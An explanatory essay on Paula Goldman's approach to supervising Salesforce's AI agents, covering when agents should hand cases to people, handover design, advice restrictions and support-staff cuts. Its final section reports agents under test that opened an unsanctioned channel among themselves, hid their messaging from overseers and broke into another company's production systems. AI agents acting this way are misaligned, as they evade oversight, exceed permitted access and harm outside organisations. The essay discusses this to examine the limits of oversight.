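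Software handles part of this problem better than either arrangement. A program can look up whether a cited case exists, and fatigue or misplaced trust won't affect the result. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, offers an automated reference checker alongside the tracker. But a lookup won't catch the AI-written arguments Hicks warns about, which rest on real cases and subtly hurt the client. Finding those still takes someone who knows the law.

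Of Goldman's two remedies, thinking first is better for such judgments than pausing before accepting an answer. A pause gives a supervisor time but no new information, and people can learn to click through it. A supervisor who writes down an answer first can compare it with the agent's. The shop's manager can't do this for every refund, but could decide twenty a week before looking at what the agent did.

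Goldman supports these remedies with stories from companies, which show that the remedies can work but not how often they do. She has said that users need the right amount of trust in AI, "not too little and not too much". A company can measure that trust. Airports test their baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A company could similarly add known errors to the cases its supervisors review, then count how many errors the supervisors catch and how many correct decisions they overturn.

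## Where the agent should stop and a person should take over

An agent is easier to supervise from a distance if it never takes on cases it is likely to handle badly. Goldman described her test for such cases to CXOTalk in 2026: "Not just can AI do something, but should it?"

Her first example comes from a friend at a healthcare company. AI can easily schedule appointments, but the company does not use it to arrange the first one after a serious diagnosis. The patient may be vulnerable, and the call begins a relationship that depends on trust.

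Her second example is 1-800Accountant, which provides financial services to small businesses in the United States. Every tax season, its clients send it a large number of questions, such as whether their return has been filed. AI answers these, which can save a client an hour of waiting, while a person handles questions about tax strategy.

### Five reasons to involve a person

Goldman doesn't set out a formal list, but her examples come down to five reasons.

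| Reason | Work for the agent | Work for a person |
|---|---|---|
| The case is new | "Where's my order?" | A problem the company hasn't seen before |
| The law regulates the advice | Whether a tax return has been filed | Tax strategy |
| The moment depends on a relationship | A routine appointment | The first appointment after a serious diagnosis |
| The decision is about managing people | Finding duplicated work across departments | Deciding what to do about it |
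| The action changes records or money | Looking up information | Thinking through possible failures before allowing the change |

The last reason is weaker than the others, because an agent that could only read would be unable to process a return.

The relationship criterion is harder to apply because it depends on the situation rather than the task. In Salesforce's *AI's Human Factor* (2025), Rob Katz, the company's responsible AI co-lead, gave scheduling an appointment as an example of something two agents could settle without him. Goldman's example involves the same task and differs only in the diagnosis, so an agent whose limits cover only the task would treat both patients alike. A fixed rule could solve this if staff marked the patient's record "call in person", because the agent could then stop without seeing the diagnosis.

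A single conversation at 1-800Accountant can also move from questions the agent should handle to ones a person should. Suppose a client learns that her return hasn't been filed and asks whether she should request an extension. Explaining how to request one is customer support, but telling her whether she should is closer to advice. Goldman gives a legal reason for involving a person here and also a commercial one, which is that tax strategy is a good occasion to build a relationship and "deepen customer value". A company will find the commercial reason less persuasive when the client isn't very profitable.

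AI can still help with work that belongs to a person. Goldman was sceptical of AI coaching for managers until she found it valuable for rehearsing hard conversations, which managers still have themselves.

### Salesforce's ban on individual advice

Salesforce sets some limits on regulated advice itself rather than leaving them all to its customers. *Trust in the Era of Agents*, the company's summary of its second impact report (May 2026), highlights a ban on using AI to give end users individualised medical, legal or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviews and approves it.

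The contract wording is stricter. Salesforce's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Policy* (version of 5 August 2025) prohibits generating individualised advice that a licensed professional would ordinarily provide, such as financial or legal advice. A separate clause prohibits individualised medical advice, treatment or diagnosis for consumers and end users.

Suppose an accountant has an agent draft a client's tax plan, then corrects and signs it. The summary's wording would allow this because a professional approved the advice, but the policy's wording would prohibit it because AI generated the advice. Under the policy, AI may help a licensed professional with tasks such as summarising, provided that it doesn't generate the advice and a qualified person reviews the output. Salesforce may have relaxed the rule after August 2025, but a violation is a material breach, so a customer should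 check the contract before relying on the summary.

The policy also requires a human to make the final decision on legally significant matters and to consider factors beyond the AI's recommendation. Without the second requirement, a customer could comply by paying someone to click "approve". The customer must also offer the people affected an explanation. For payday lending, Salesforce bans automated decision-making even when a human has the final say.

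According to the summary, Salesforce reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 customer-facing capabilities before deployment in its 2026 financial year. The summary doesn't include how many of these Salesforce changed or rejected.

### A sensitive case inside a routine request

Salesforce's *Responsible AI in practice* describes an agent that takes complaints about public services and routes them to the right staff. Reviewers realised that people might use it to report abuse, and that a bad response could harm them. Salesforce tested the agent on emotionally complex messages, limited which sensitive complaints it could take, and let people ask for a human at any point.

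These measures work best when a person's complaint is openly about abuse. Suppose a tenant in public housing writes: "The lock on my front door is broken again. He kicked it in on Sunday. Can someone come this week?" The agent classifies this as a repair, books a locksmith for Thursday and sends a cheerful confirmation. Nothing prompts it to call in a person, because repairs are familiar, nobody asked for regulated advice, and booking a locksmith is low-risk. A good clerk would have noticed that a man kicked in her door, which may be a sign of abuse.

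Letting her ask for a human may not help, because she might not want to raise the subject herself. The agent needs a trigger that checks every message for signs of danger, whatever the request is. Suppose the housing office gets 10,000 repair requests a month, 20 of which contain such signs. A trigger that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would send staff about 218 messages. At five minutes each, staff would spend about 18 hours to find 18 tenants who would otherwise have got only a locksmith. This seems clearly worth it, even though more than 90% of the flags are false alarms.

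The employee who takes over also needs to know how to contact her safely, since a text about abuse could appear on a phone she shares with the man who broke the door. Salesforce removed the agent's preset configurations so each public body has to set it up deliberately. That makes sense because local services differ, but a public body that doesn't think of this case may never add the trigger.

### How a handover works

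In Goldman's approach, a trigger can make an agent refuse a task, hand it to a person, or only notify someone. A notification is a much weaker safeguard than a handover because the agent may continue the task before anyone reads it.

Salesforce designed its sales agent to hand emails to a person when they concern subjects outside its topics or missing from its library of company information. It also hands over questions it can't answer confidently, including culturally sensitive ones, such as those about religious attire. If a prospect uses offensive language, the agent stops emailing them and doesn't hand the conversation to anyone. This is fine for unwanted sales emails, but a customer who swears because a shop has charged her twice still needs help.

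Salesforce's own support agent escalates cases that are complex, extremely urgent or in need of judgment, according to Fortune (2026). These are reasonable triggers, but the model has to recognise them, and it will not hand over a case it is confidently wrong about. A fixed rule, such as sending every refund above €200 to a person, applies even when the model misjudges the case.

Salesforce's main example of a smooth handover is the sales agent, which copies a sales manager on each email or shares it in Slack. This gives the manager context but doesn't require a decision. If the agent sends 300 emails a day, the manager will probably stop reading them. For the service agent, Salesforce promises a "smooth handoff" to a service representative but doesn't describe what the representative receives.

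In a useful handover at the shoe shop from the earlier examples, the agent might tell the representative that the customer wants €240 back for a damaged pair, that it has opened a return but paid nothing, that it promised her an answer by five o'clock, and that it stopped because of the €200 limit. The handover should include the full conversation in case the summary omits something, and the list of completed actions should come from the shop's records.

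Cases also have to go back to the agent. In *From Code to Conscience*, Goldman said that her team was exploring handovers in both directions. If the representative makes an exception and the customer writes again the next day, an agent with no record of the exception may refuse what the representative promised.

### Giving an agent more to do

The stopping point can move as a company gains experience. Her lawyer friend makes this point by comparing an agent to a junior employee. The shoe shop could first let its agent look up orders, then prepare refunds for approval, then pay refunds of up to €50. After 300 correct refunds in a row, the shop could be about 95% confident that the error rate for similar refunds is below 1%, but it would have learned little about how the agent would handle a disputed €400 refund.

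The comparison has limits, and Goldman says her friend isn't conflating people and AI. An employee who hears about a mistake usually stops making it, but an agent may repeat it until someone changes its instructions, possibly in a thousand conversations in one afternoon. When the shop switches to a new model, it has in effect hired someone else, so it should repeat its tests before giving the new model the old one's permissions.

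Goldman also warns against widening the agent's scope just because it saves money. A company might deflect every call to AI and then lose customers because they can't reach a person. Suppose it deflects 10,000 calls and saves €5 on each, for a total of €50,000. If 1% of those callers leave and each would have brought in €600 of profit, the company loses €60,000, and that loss appears later than the saving and outside the support budget.

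Outside surveys partly support her view. HR Dive cites one by HubSpot and SurveyMonkey in which more than four in five people preferred human support even when waiting times were the same. In a Verizon study, 88% of consumers were satisfied with digital customer service led by humans, against 60% for service by AI alone. But stated preferences only weakly predict whether people will stop being customers, and many would probably rather get an instant answer about a parcel than talk to someone about it.

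### Who draws the line

Arsalan Khan, a viewer of the CXOTalk interview, asked whether companies that write their own AI ethics will produce a hodgepodge, and what regulators should do. Goldman replied that basic rules should apply across society, including old ones such as the ban on discrimination and new ones such as the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. Beyond these rules, she wants companies and individuals to experiment, with vendors supplying trustworthy technology and customers choosing how to use it.

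Goldman would have a company's IT department set basic standards for the technology, and leave the teams closest to the work to set standards for each use. She also wants employees to have a say, because they know where things go wrong. A friend of hers visited a car factory where the people teaching workers to deal with robots had worked on the shop floor themselves and built apps around failures they had seen there.

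People who deal with the agent from outside have less influence in this arrangement. Salesforce's policy requires its customers to give people a way to reach a human only "when required by law", so a shopper's access to one may depend on where she lives. Salesforce could require this everywhere, and its rule on payday lending shows it is willing to restrict customers without waiting for legislation.

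### Objections from both sides

Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at MIT's business school, thinks companies already involve people too often. In *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks with AI*, an excerpt from a 2026 book, he argues that firms will fall behind if they keep a human in the loop for decisions a machine "could have made yesterday". He compares such decisions to emergency braking, where a car can react before its driver has perceived the danger. He thinks human hesitation is a bottleneck rather than a safety feature in pricing, supply chains and customer support.

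Cheek and Goldman agree on a lot. Cheek would leave decisions to people where delegation could do real damage, and he admits that a new agent brings a "reliability tax", because checking its work at first takes longer than doing the work. But he treats customer support as one category, whereas Goldman divides it. Her division is better, because Cheek's argument is strong for order status but weak for tax strategy. In his braking example, a half-second delay can cause a crash, but waiting until an accountant is free rarely makes a client's tax strategy worse.

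The opposite objection is that companies hand over too much. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the more control people cede to an agent, the greater the risks to people. They warn most strongly about agents that can write and run new code. An Agentforce agent that chooses from a builder's list of actions has much less freedom, so Goldman can accept this warning and still defend her product. But the risk they describe rises gradually, so their argument also applies each time a company widens an agent's scope. Goldman's best reply is that good limits can reduce the risk of each new permission, though whether they reduce it enough depends on the permission.

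### Who is left to take over

Handing difficult cases to people works only if enough people are available. In a 2025 podcast interview, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he had cut the company's support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because "I need less heads". AI was handling half of customer interactions, according to Fox Business' *Salesforce cuts 4,000 jobs due to AI, CEO says*.

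This is hard to reconcile with *Human-AI Partnership*, in which Goldman, Castillo Martinez and colleagues wrote that companies were finding agents valuable "not as replacements, but as powerful augmentations" to their staff. According to its chief executive, Salesforce replaced a large share of its support team with agents.

The cuts don't necessarily mean that escalated customers wait longer. Fortune reported that Salesforce's support caseload fell by 8%, or more than 170,000 cases, in a year. If that caseload includes only cases that reach people, and the periods roughly match, 56% as many staff now handle 92% as many cases, about 66% more per person. If it also includes cases handled by AI, and AI now resolves half of the total, each person has about 17% fewer cases than before.

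Those remaining cases are probably harder, though, because the agent takes the easy ones. Benioff has said that agents cannot resolve a lot of what they get, and that it has to go to humans. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* reports that he also found it "stunning" that customers gave the agent and the staff about the same satisfaction scores. But if the staff get the harder cases, equal scores don't show that the agent is as good as they are. Better evidence would be how long escalated customers wait, and how many give up before a person answers.

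The effect on skills may take longer to appear. *From Code to Conscience* raises the question of whether Salesforce is responsible for entry-level jobs that agents eliminate. Those jobs also matter to Goldman's model, because people often learn to handle difficult cases by handling hundreds of easy ones.

### Goldman on AI taking over

Michael Krigsman, the CXOTalk host, asked Goldman whether the idea of AI taking over ever scares her. She said she approaches the subject with humility, because no one knows exactly how fast the technology will progress or what it will do next. She recommends building in the right controls and security, testing products with hostile inputs, and making sure people can monitor AI. She also wants buyers to demand these measures from vendors. If all of this goes well, she thinks, "we are in a much better position" to handle emerging risks.

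This is sensible advice for a company choosing a customer service agent, but it leaves out agents that get around their controls. Bolling (2026) describes such a case in *When the machine should stop and call a human*. In July 2026, about 1,200 instances of agents that OpenAI was testing found an unsanctioned way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The breach lasted three days before OpenAI's security team realised that its own agents were responsible.

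Goldman gave her interview two months later and didn't discuss how her approach would deal with such a case. Her stopping rules depend on the agent stopping when it reaches a limit, and an audit trail is of little use for messages sent through a channel it doesn't record. A shoe shop's agent with six permitted actions is far less dangerous than a swarm of agents probing for security weaknesses. But Agentforce can run on models from outside companies, and a shop can demand better monitoring from Salesforce but has little influence over how those companies train and test their models.

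Goldman says she wrote *Manage the Machine* partly because she disliked the story of AI as a "godlike force" that only a few researchers could understand. She thinks managing AI is "not that complicated" and mostly takes good delegation. That may well be true when agents handle order status and tax questions, but delegation is a poor guide to managing agents that ignore their instructions.
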